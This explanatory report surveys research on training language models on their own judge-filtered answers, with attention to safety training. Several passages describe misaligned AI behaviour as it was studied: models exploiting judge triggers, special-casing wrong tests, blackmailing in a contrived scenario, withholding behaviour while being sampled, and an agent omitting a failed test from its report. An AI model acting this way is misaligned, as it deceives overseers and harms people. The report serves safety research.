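Nobody gave the network a correct answer to a sum of more than 16 digits, and nobody checked its answers. This is a counterexample to "it only amplifies", if that means the final model can't do anything the first one couldn't. Each step was still amplification, because the network was already usually right about sums slightly longer than those it had practised. Harder tasks, such as multiplication and finding the shortest path through a maze, needed a filter because mistakes built up from round to round. Discarding answers that were too short and taking a majority vote were enough to prevent this.

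People supplied the order of the problems. Unlike sums, jailbreaks have no obvious scale of difficulty. The closest substitute may be the pass rate, meaning how often the model answers a given prompt safely. A developer could train on prompts that the model already answers safely half the time, then sample new answers to the rest and see whether some prompts that used to fail now get a safe answer. None of the safety experiments described earlier worked up from easy prompts to hard ones in this way, so it isn't known how far the method would get.

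### Combining parts the model already has

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asked whether testing the parts of a task separately can predict what training will achieve. The parts were two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models to perform each operation almost perfectly, but never showed them a problem that mixed the two. Some copies then received 100 or 300 worked examples of mixed sequences. Finally, every copy received the same reinforcement learning on mixed problems. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on new mixed problems before and after reinforcement learning.

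| Model | No mixed examples | 100 mixed examples | 300 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Knowing both operations did not help the two Qwen models, because they never produced a complete correct solution for the training to reward. Before training, the Gemma model also solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. But Qu found in the training logs that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. A test of coverage can therefore miss a behaviour that never appears on the test prompts but very occasionally appears on the training set.

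Once the model had some successes, training increased the share of problems it could solve. For the Qwen2.5 model with 300 mixed examples, pass@64 rose from 53.3% to 97.1%. This doesn't contradict the results of Yue and colleagues, because their models already solved most of the problems within 256 attempts and so had less room to improve.

Testing the parts was less informative than counting complete solutions. Qu gave other copies 300 mixed examples and no separate practice in the adding operation. These copies sometimes used the operation correctly inside a mixed problem, but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that testing the parts improves the prediction.

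These were reinforcement-learning runs. Their failures carry over directly to filtered fine-tuning, since a filter that accepts nothing leaves nothing to train on, but their successes may not. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* compared the two methods on puzzles that require chaining simple symbol-rewriting rules. The model trained with reinforcement learning learned to solve new puzzles that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning brought early improvement that then levelled off. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* likewise reports that reinforcement learning can build new skills by composing old ones. If these results hold up more widely, showing that reinforcement learning can create new combinations is little evidence that filtered fine-tuning can.

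Both methods work much better when the model gets help with its first successes. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) had models apply chains of four text operations. After supervised training on such combinations, accuracy was about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Without the supervised training, reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3%, even with twice as many tokens.

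### Opening unsolved problems with outside help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the least outside help that would help a stuck model improve at competition mathematics. They sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem and recorded which attempt, if any, was the first correct one. They then picked 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solved but that seemed closest to its limit. They trained the model with SFT on a teacher's reasoning for these 20 problems, then ran ordinary reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

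With the extra steps, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning without them lowered it by 0.5 points. Of 538 test problems that the original models had not solved in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. The total left unsolved fell only to 350, because 38 problems that the original models had solved were no longer solved.

There are reasons to doubt the exact size of the gain. For one Qwen2.5 model, the reported percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. Some starting scores are also surprisingly low. The 8B Qwen3 model solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt, whereas the 4B Qwen3 model in Lee and Liang's experiments scored 59.3% on the 2026 contest before any self-training. Limits on answer length or problems with the answer format may have lowered the starting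 scores, in which case the models could already solve some of the problems counted as new. The main comparison also changes both the choice of training problems and the teacher's help, so it can't separate their effects.

Training that includes the teacher's reasoning is no longer pure self-distillation, though it uses only about 20 such examples per cycle. If a wanted behaviour never appears in the samples, writing a few good examples by hand may be a better use of effort than drawing thousands more samples.

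### Which safe behaviours may be missing

Coverage is seldom the problem for refusal. Only 5 of Gupta and colleagues' 5,000 jailbreaks drew a harmful answer every time, so the model mainly has to learn when to refuse and when to comply. Reinforcement learning appears to be good at teaching this kind of choice. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught copies of a small Qwen model one or both of two strategies for arithmetic puzzles, each suited to a different type of puzzle. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, copies taught only one strategy levelled off at about 50% or 60% accuracy. Copies taught both learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. No copy developed a strategy it had not been taught.

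Other safe behaviours may have much poorer coverage, especially those that depend on events in the middle of a long task. Suppose an agent is writing software, one of its tests fails silently, and the developer wants the final report to say so. The agent has to notice the failure, remember it until the end, and mention it without being asked. As an invented but not unreasonable example, it might notice the failure in 30% of runs, remember it in 30% of those, and mention it in 10% of the runs where it remembers. The pass rate is then 0.9%, and 64 complete runs would have only a 44% chance of including at least one honest report. Stopping halfway through a task that turns out to be harmful, or correcting a mistake made many steps earlier, could be similarly rare. These are guesses, so a developer should measure the pass rates before relying on self-training.

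When the pass rate is close to zero, it helps to know why. Qu suggests giving the model the first steps of a good solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. For the software agent, one could stop a run just before the final report, point out the failed test, and see whether the report mentions it. If it does, the agent can admit the failure but has difficulty doing so without help. Prompt-steered sampling, or a hint like the one in STaR's rationalisation step, might then produce the first honest reports for the filter to keep. If the agent hides the failure even when it is pointed out, more samples are unlikely to help much, and the examples probably have to come from another source.

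All these measurements depend on the samples reflecting what the model can do. If a model withheld a behaviour while a developer was sampling from it, the judge would have no examples of that behaviour to select.

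## How the judge's mistakes reach the model

Even when the samples include good answers, the judge has to tell them from the bad ones, and any bad answer it accepts becomes a training example. The damage depends on how often the judge errs, and even more on whether it errs at random or keeps accepting the same kind of bad answer.

### How many bad answers get through

Suppose a share $b$ of the model's answers are bad, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the good answers and a share $f$ of the bad ones. Out of all the samples, $bf$ are bad and accepted, and $(1-b)t$ are good and accepted. The share of bad answers in the training set is then

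$$b' = \frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)\,t}$$

If 10% of the answers are bad, and the judge accepts 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, 2.3% of the training set is bad. The effect of repeating this is easier to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{b'}{1-b'} = \frac{f}{t} \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

Each pass through the filter multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $f/t$, which is about 0.21 here. If the judge's errors are random and the model learns the filtered distribution exactly, a second round leaves 0.5% bad answers and a third leaves 0.1%.

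Now suppose the same fifth of the bad answers always passes, for example because the judge misses harmful instructions inside a story. The first round still leaves 2.3%. But the judge accepts every bad answer that remains, so further rounds remove none of them. If the judge keeps rejecting 5% of the good answers at random, the bad share rises slightly, to 2.4% after the second round.

A test on fresh samples would give both judges the same error rate. Most classifiers return the same verdict whenever they see the same text, so running each judge twice wouldn't tell them apart either. In practice, an error is random if it follows no pattern that the model could learn.

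The formula also implies that the training data are worst for the prompts that most need correcting. With the same judge, if a jailbreak gets a harmful answer 90% of the time, 65% of the accepted answers to it are harmful. At 95%, the share rises to 80%. Keeping only one accepted answer per prompt gives the answers to these prompts more weight than keeping them all would.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the judge accepted an answer, then had human experts check accepted answers from each group. The experts marked 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. These rates are surprisingly high for mathematics, probably because the experts also counted correct answers with faulty reasoning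 as wrong.

More sampling can still improve the model overall. In another experiment, Rao and colleagues changed the answer key to "0" for 20% of the problems. With 16 samples per problem, the model produced the false answer in 28.1% of cases, compared with 4.3% with two samples. But after four rounds, the 16-sample model scored 19.1% on mathematics tests and the two-sample model 12.7%, probably because the 16-sample model had about four times as many training examples. Their method trains on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, so filtered fine-tuning might respond differently.

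### What bad examples cost

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* provides the most careful measurements. It uses filtered fine-tuning and varies the judge while keeping the amount of training data fixed. In its first task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reads a one-paragraph description of a game and writes a complete project for the Godot game engine. The judge starts the project and accepts it only if the engine reports no errors. The model first trained on 111 reference projects. In each later round, it wrote eight projects for each training description. The researchers added up to two accepted projects per description to the reference projects, then retrained the model from its original weights.

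The share of projects that started cleanly rose over three rounds from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%, on 25 descriptions from game types the model had not trained on. The share of descriptions with at least one such project in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%.

The researchers then repeated the first round with a more lenient judge, which only opened each project and closed it again. It accepted 887 of the model's 888 projects, although only 73 of them passed the strict check. Both versions of the round trained the model on 67 of its own projects, but with the lenient judge, 54 of the 67 were broken. The resulting model produced clean projects 8.6% of the time, so the lenient judge had eliminated the whole gain from the original first round.

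Even the strict judge tests only whether a game starts, not whether it matches the description. A separate language model, which played no part in the training, checked for a match. Over the three rounds, the number of projects per 100 that both started and matched the description rose from 5.0 to 14.4, but their share of the projects that started fell from about 57% to 34%. The model improved much faster at passing the judge's test than at making the games the researchers wanted. Part of this fall may have occurred because the trained model also got projects to start for harder descriptions.

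The second task was introductory programming, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The researchers built three training sets of 1,300 programs each, using a different acceptance rule for each, and tested the resulting models on 470 new problems.

| Programs in the training set | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before self-training) | 20.4% | 41.5% |
| Pass every test | 25.5% | 44.8% |
| Pass at least half the tests, but not all | 22.5% | 41.0% |
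| Have valid syntax, but fail at least one test | 20.3% | 38.3% |

The loosest rule did not change single-attempt accuracy but reduced coverage by 3 points. Programs that passed only half the tests were still useful, presumably because most of their code was right. The comparison puts the two looser rules at a disadvantage because their sets exclude fully correct programs, which a real lenient judge would also accept. When fully correct programs were included, the half-the-tests rule came within about a point of the strict one.

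To measure the effect of errors, the researchers replaced some of the correct programs with wrong ones for the same problems, keeping the total number of programs fixed. The last column shows what the gain would be if it were proportional to the share of correct programs.

| Correct programs in the training set | Gain in pass@1 (points) | Proportional gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
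| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.46 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The match is very close, so a training set that is half correct gives about half the gain. But the wrong programs did more harm than just taking up places. In a separate test with 944 correct programs, removing a quarter of them lowered accuracy by 0.91 points, while replacing that quarter with wrong programs lowered it by 2.17. Replacing it with copies of the remaining correct programs caused no measurable loss. The extra harm may be limited because the wrong programs are all wrong in different ways, so the model can learn little from them as a group.

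A judge's mistakes could do more damage in safety training, because the harmful answers it misses all comply with the request. In a training set of 1,200 examples, 2.3% is about 28 harmful answers. Ten examples were enough to bring back refusals in Xie and colleagues' reasoning model, so 28 examples of compliance might noticeably weaken them.

### When false rejects are cheap

False rejects did almost no harm in the programming task. The researchers sampled 48 programs per problem and built training sets of 944 programs. Hiding three quarters of each problem's correct programs, while keeping the training set the same size by drawing more from the rest, lowered accuracy on new problems by 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.74 to a gain of 0.63. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.58 points, and by 2.17 in the repeat run.

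The error-share formula gives the same result. Only the ratio $f/t$ affects the quality of the training set, so a judge that accepts 19% of good answers and 4% of bad ones leaves 2.3% bad answers, the same as a judge that accepts 95% and 20%. The stricter judge needs five times as many samples. Extra samples also help more with a strict judge. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points when programs had to pass every test, but made no measurable difference when they only had to pass half.

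But the experiment hid correct programs at random within each problem, and every problem stayed in the training set, so it doesn't cover a judge that rejects one whole kind of good answer. In the earlier example, a model refuses a dangerous request flatly 60% of the time and with an explanation 25% of the time. If the judge rejects three quarters of all refusals at random, flat refusals still outnumber explained ones by 2.4 to 1 among those it accepts. If it instead rejects every explained refusal, perhaps because the explanation mentions the dangerous subject, it rejects only 29% of the good answers, yet the model learns never to explain its refusals.

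The same could happen with harmless prompts. A judge that rejects helpful answers to requests for violent fiction, and accepts refusals, would teach the model to refuse such requests, even if the judge were accurate on average. False rejections in safety training therefore do little harm only if they are spread evenly across the different kinds of good answer. Developers can check this by comparing the judge's verdicts on each kind.

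False rejects also do more harm than false accepts in reinforcement learning, where the update makes a rejected answer less probable. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* repeats the comparison with GRPO, using a judge that either rejected a quarter of the correct programs or accepted a quarter of the wrong ones. By the end of training, the model's average score on the true tests was 0.696 with an accurate judge, 0.629 with false accepts and 0.608 with false rejects. On new problems, the results were too uncertain to show which kind of error was worse.

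### What repeated rounds do to a blind spot

In one ideal round, the bad answers that the judge misses become only slightly more common. If the judge in the four-answer example mistakes partial compliance for a refusal, partial compliance rises from 10% to 10.5%, while full compliance disappears. A second round with the same judge would change nothing. The danger is greater when the model keeps producing new samples during training.

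Reinforcement learning is the extreme case. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of judge errors in reinforcement learning and concludes that whether the model can learn to exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, a Qwen2.5 model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, researchers made the judge wrongly accept answers containing the word "python". The model learned to exploit this trigger, and its true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate judge. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

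Such triggers also occur by accident. Some language-model judges accept an answer that contains only a standard opening for a chain of reasoning. In one training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A few rounds of filtered fine-tuning give a model much less opportunity to find and exploit an error like this. Anyone who reads the accepted answers would notice it, but the model could increasingly exploit a subtler error without anyone noticing.

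#### Convergence to the judge's beliefs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove what happens in a simple setting, linear regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ from inputs $x$ using a list of coefficients. Call the true coefficients $\theta^*$, the judge's belief about them $\theta_c$, and the model's estimate after $k$ rounds $\theta_k$. In each round the model generates data from its own estimate, and the judge accepts a data point if

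$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

Here $r$ sets how strict the judge is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model then refits its coefficients to the accepted data. For a suitable choice of inputs, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \le \rho^{2k}\, \mathbb{E}\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2 + \text{sampling noise}$$

with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted data points keeps growing, the noise term goes to zero and the model ends up at $\theta_c$, the judge's belief, wherever the truth lies. In their simulations, a stricter judge got the model there faster but did not change where it ended.

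Suppose a coefficient's true value is 10, the judge's estimate is 11, and the model's estimate starts at 7. The judge mostly rejects values far from 11, so each round of training raises the model's estimate. This reduces the error until the estimate passes 10, after which each round increases the error, and the model ends with an error of 1. That is better than the starting error of 3, but a model that started at 9.5 would end up worse than it began. A developer who sees improvement in the first few rounds can't conclude that more rounds will help.

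An ideal second round does nothing, but the regression model keeps changing in later rounds because it always spreads its data around its estimate by the same amount. It therefore can't copy the filtered distribution, and some of its new data always fall outside the judge's limits. A language model that could copy the accepted answers exactly would stop changing after one round, at whatever mixture the judge accepts. Real language models are somewhere in between, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of change than to the end point.

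Yi and colleagues also trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then put it through 40 rounds of training on the 10% of its own images that a judge rated most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off. With weaker judges, it levelled off sooner or got worse. They tested a language model on summarising news too, but its judge compared each summary with a human-written one, so that experiment shows that the gains level off but not what a flawed judge would do.

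#### Errors the judge can't measure

Watching the error rate between rounds won't reveal these problems to a developer if the same judge measures that rate. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers questions, a stronger one judges the answers, and a teacher model replaces the ones the judge rejects. The questions came from mathematics benchmarks with answer keys, but the judge did not see the keys.

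One experiment used a training loop with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. By the judge's estimate, about 3% of the answers that reached users were wrong, and this estimate barely changed from round to round. The true figure varied between 14% and 32%.

This loop trained the cheap model on the teacher's corrections to rejected answers, and the training made the model worse. We therefore can't use it to learn how errors accumulate in self-distillation, where a model trains on its own accepted answers. Rajput and colleagues also ran it with only one random seed. The gap between the two error rates is more general, because it also appeared in an untrained copy of the system, which stayed near 13%.

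Rajput and colleagues also measured $f$, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, for models of different sizes. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $f$ rose from 12% for a model with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, and was about level from 7 to 32 billion. They attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler mistakes. The questions that a strong model still gets wrong are also harder, which would make its answers harder to judge. Either way, a judge good enough for the first round may accept a larger share of the remaining errors as the model improves.

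A stronger judge reduced the problem. On hard mathematics questions, where the 7B model was wrong 39% of the time, GPT-4o-mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. By the error-share formula, at least 21% of the answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted were wrong, compared with about 4% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers. These rejections add a lot of work in Rajput and colleagues' system, which has to replace every rejected answer, but filtered training can usually make up for them by generating more samples.

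### Why choosing the highest score can favour errors

Training on the best of $N$ answers makes blind spots grow much faster than a yes/no filter does. Suppose one answer in 100 is a persuasive but harmful one that the judge scores above everything else. A yes/no filter with a pass rate of 50% would raise its share from 1% to 2%. Best-of-$N$ picks it whenever it appears among the samples, so its share becomes $1 - 0.99^N$:

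| Samples per prompt | Share of chosen answers that are harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |

Repeating the process works like drawing more samples. If the model fits the chosen answers perfectly, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and three rounds to one of best-of-64. Even if a developer drew only four samples per prompt as a precaution, the figure would still reach 47% by the third round.

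The underlying problem is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. An answer can get the top score because it is very good or because the judge has overrated it. As $N$ grows, the top-scoring answers get closer together in true quality, and the judge's errors may decide which one wins.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions which best-of-$N$ satisfies, true quality either moves steadily in one direction or turns exactly once as selection gets stronger. Quality can rise and then fall, which they call reward hacking. The theorem also allows quality to improve steadily, decline from the start, or fall and then recover, although they describe reward hacking as inevitable. The outcome depends on how the judge's scores relate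 to true quality.

One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with scores altered so that the judge was accurate except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant lower quality. As $N$ increased, quality under best-of-$N$ rose and then fell. Even when the judge was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, a less greedy selection method gave about 10% better quality than best-of-$N$ from around 50 samples onwards. Small reward models trained on partly mislabelled preferences produced the same rise and fall in some runs.

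The less greedy method, called soft best-of-$N$, picks an answer $y_i$ with score $s_i$ at random, with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

When $\lambda$ is zero, every sample has an equal chance of being chosen, and when it is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-$N$. Setting $\lambda$ well requires some measurements of true quality. Khalaf and colleagues selected answers at inference time and did not train on them, but a model trained on best-of-$N$ answers learns to imitate the same selection. In ReST, reward-model scores kept rising after human ratings had stopped improving, which fits this pattern.

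A stricter judge helped a lot in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* because it required a program to pass every test, which added checks that a wrong program was likely to fail. Here, a stricter judge can do harm because it only requires a higher score from the same reward model, which adds no new information. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, a higher threshold removes good answers before those bad ones.

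### How accurate safety judges are

All this would matter less if safety judges rarely made mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels. One of the judges is Llama-Guard-3, the classifier that ThinkSafe relied on and one of the three that voted in Gupta and colleagues' Llama experiments. The answers came from four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, under five kinds of attack. People rated each answer from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful.

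On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin flip. Moving the threshold between safe and harmful would not fix this. On Llama 3.1 answers, one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%.

These figures do not apply to every answer that a safety filter checks. To save effort, the researchers had people label only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and harmful answers that the flagging judge had missed. The missed answers matter most for filtering because a filter would let them through. So the study can't supply a value of $f$ for the formula, but it does show that current judges can hardly tell which of the flagged answers are actually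 harmful.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) examines whether judges agree with each other. Six language models judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to 300 prompts about regulated advice and automated decisions, in areas such as finance and hiring, and 56 prompts about violence, crime and similar topics. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce.

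| Question put to the judges (English) | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is the answer helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |

On regulated advice, the judges gave the same safety verdict 74% of the time, but this was no better than chance because most of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The judges were applying different standards, and without human labels the study can't show which judge was right. A developer who uses one of these judges as a filter also adopts its standard, perhaps without knowing it.

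The judges agreed most on whether the model had refused a violent or criminal request. This could push safety training towards refusals, since a judge is more likely to reject a partly helpful answer. The judges' safety verdicts could also change when researchers reworded answers to regulated questions without changing their meaning. If a model samples the same bad answer in many wordings, one of them may well pass the filter.

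### What reduces the damage

#### Several judges

If judges made independent errors, a small panel would be enough to correct for them. Suppose 10% of the answers are bad, and each of three judges accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Filtering with one judge would leave 2.3% bad answers in the training data. Requiring at least two judges to accept each answer would lower that share to 1.2%, and requiring all three would lower it to 0.1%. But if the judges share a blind spot and accept the same bad answers, the share stays above 2% under either rule.

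Real judges share many of their errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of all answers but on only 17% of those that the other three got wrong. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but wrong. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a study in which the votes of nine leading language models, used as judges, gave about as much information as two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine votes closed at most 11% of the gap to nine independent votes.

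Rajput and colleagues report a better result, but from a simulation with a simple classifier. Four judges with independent blind spots reduced the final error rate from 25% to 14%. The blind spots were independent by design, so this reduction is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. A panel is more likely to help if it combines judges that work in different ways, such as a classifier, a language model with written rules, and a check on what an agent actually did.

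#### Human audits

People can find blind spots that judges share. If 2.3% of the accepted answers are bad, reading 100 of them gives a 90% chance of seeing at least one. Reading more would show whether the bad answers have something in common, which distinguishes a blind spot from random errors. Concentrating on prompts with low pass rates makes sense, because the error-share formula and Rao and colleagues' human checks both suggest that false accepts are most common there.

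Auditing randomly chosen items doesn't correct much by itself. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, checking 40% of all items and training on the corrections lowered the error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most checks fell on items the judge had already judged correctly. Gupta and Joshi describe a reinforcement-learning study in which a fully reliable judge took over on every tenth training step. This turned a lasting plateau into a delay, but the reliable judge had to take over on every second step to prevent collapse.

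Using what an audit finds to repair the judge may be more efficient. In another study from the survey, researchers fine-tuned a judge on tricks that had fooled it. The average number of false accepts during training fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses they had caused did not recur. A new search still found tricks that fooled the repaired judges between 9% and 31% of the time, so developers would have to keep searching.

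#### A separate judge for evaluation

Using a different judge for the final test can reveal errors that the training judge missed, though it doesn't make the model safer. How many it reveals depends on how different the two judges are. Rao and colleagues had two language models recheck accepted mathematics answers that human experts had already checked. In the hardest group, the experts found 49% of the answers wrong, while one language model found 24% wrong and the other 13%. A second automated judge is therefore much better than none, but if it finds no errors, that is only weak evidence that the training set had none.

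It is safest to keep a set of human-labelled answers that neither judge has influenced, and to score the model's latest answers by hand from time to time, because a judge that was accurate on the first round's answers may be less accurate on later ones. Even careful human labelling covers only what a reader can see in an answer, and some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless.

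## Unwanted traits that pass through a correct filter

Training a model on its own filtered answers can do harm even if the judge makes no mistakes and every answer in the training set is good. In 2025, a group of alignment researchers fine-tuned a model only on honest solutions to programming problems, and afterwards it cheated more often.

### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but the wrong test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

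The researchers told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if it had to special-case the wrong ones, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. Under this instruction it hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten solutions to each problem and used a language-model judge to keep only honest ones. They then checked the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final training set held 146 honest solutions, each preceded by GPT-4o-mini's reasoning.

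After training on these solutions with the instruction still in the prompt, one copy of GPT-4o-mini hacked less on new problems of the same kind. Another copy, trained with the instruction removed as in prompt-steered sampling, hacked significantly more than the original model.

The reasoning is the most likely cause. The model mentioned the test cases in half of its reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one of them was wrong in 20%. In some traces, it considered working around the wrong test but then solved the problem properly. A model trained on such traces without the instruction learns to think about the tests unprompted.

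To see how this can outweigh the honest endings, one can split the hacking rate by the kind of reasoning $r$ that comes first:

$$P(\text{hack}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{hack} \mid r)$$

Suppose a hypothetical model thinks about the tests in 10% of its answers and hacks in half of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall hacking rate is 9.5%. Under the instruction, it thinks about the tests far more often, so half of the honest training examples contain such reasoning. If training makes the model reason this way half the time, and makes it a third less likely to hack after either kind of reasoning, the overall rate rises to 18%. An ideal round of training would stop the model from hacking after any kind of reasoning, but 146 examples are unlikely to achieve that.

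The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions, leaving out the instruction during training. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot before training. This fits the same account, since a model that already reasons about the tests most of the time has less to learn from the reasoning than from the honest endings. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it.

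The researchers report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt, and that model may have learned mainly to hack when told to.

The most useful test the researchers had not run is to train on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, something in the honest code itself would be passing on the trait. The researchers agreed that this test would be informative. Their evidence also comes from a single kind of task, although they first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

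### Persistence and transmission

In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the model wrote all the data under an instruction that the trained copy did not receive. In plain self-distillation, a model trains on its own answers, and the prompt is the same for writing and training.

A filter can then only change how common existing traits are. If 10% of the answers show a trait that the judge does not look for, the error-share formula gives two results. The trait stays at 10% if those answers pass as often as the others, and rises to 14% if they pass 90% of the time and the others 60%. In the invented example above, sampling without the instruction would leave reasoning about the tests in only 5.5% of the honest solutions, because rejecting the hacks also removes much of that reasoning. The same amount of training would then lower the hacking rate from 9.5% to 5%.

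Transmission means that the model acquires a trait it lacked, or had only weakly, because the writer of the training data had it. The writer must therefore differ from the learner in some way, for example by being another model, having different weights or following an added instruction. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used this point to design an experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. They expected a model to change very little if it trained on its own unfiltered answers, so they discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a".

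ThinkSafe deliberately makes the model that writes the answers differ from the model that learns from them, by instructing the writer to refuse. Developers can also create a difference without noticing, for example by restarting from the original weights each round. Anything the writer picked up in earlier rounds could then pass to the fresh copy through its answers, even though the developer restarted partly to get rid of it.

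An unwanted trait that merely persists through training can also be a serious problem. A model that deceives users in a way no judge detects may still do so after several rounds of training on approved answers, and by then the developer may trust it more.

### Dropping prompts and replacing answers

Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team studied three unwanted traits that a Gemini model had acquired in fine-tuning and that filtering had not reliably removed. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. When summarising documents dated 2026, it doubted that the year was really 2026. In a contrived office scenario, it sometimes used a person's secret for blackmail.

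To find where these traits came from, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model that did not show the traits. They kept the prompts fixed and varied which model wrote the answers. One run used answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another used the answers already in Olmo's data, which the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. Blackmail and date confusion appeared after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the answers in Olmo's data. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 produced a similar pattern, with the fine-tuned model's scores roughly following those of the model that wrote the answers. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

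The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to produce the trait, and doing the reverse removed it. For blackmail, 540 prompts that led to role play had the same effect.

However, when the team dropped those prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, both traits stayed almost unchanged, apparently because milder or related behaviour in the remaining answers was enough to produce them. Replacing the answers worked because it gave the model examples of different behaviour in those situations. When the prompts were dropped, the model had no such examples and generalised from Gemini's other answers.

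Seven explanations were on the team's list for why filtering fails.

| Explanation | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples of the trait | Still possible, and could explain why dropping prompts did so little |
| Subliminal learning, in which unrelated text carries the trait between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because writer and student had different starting weights |
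| The student learns that it is Gemini and acts as it has read that Gemini acts | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The student infers what kind of assistant would write all these answers, including the trait | Mild support, because date confusion rose smoothly as random Gemini answers replaced Olmo's |
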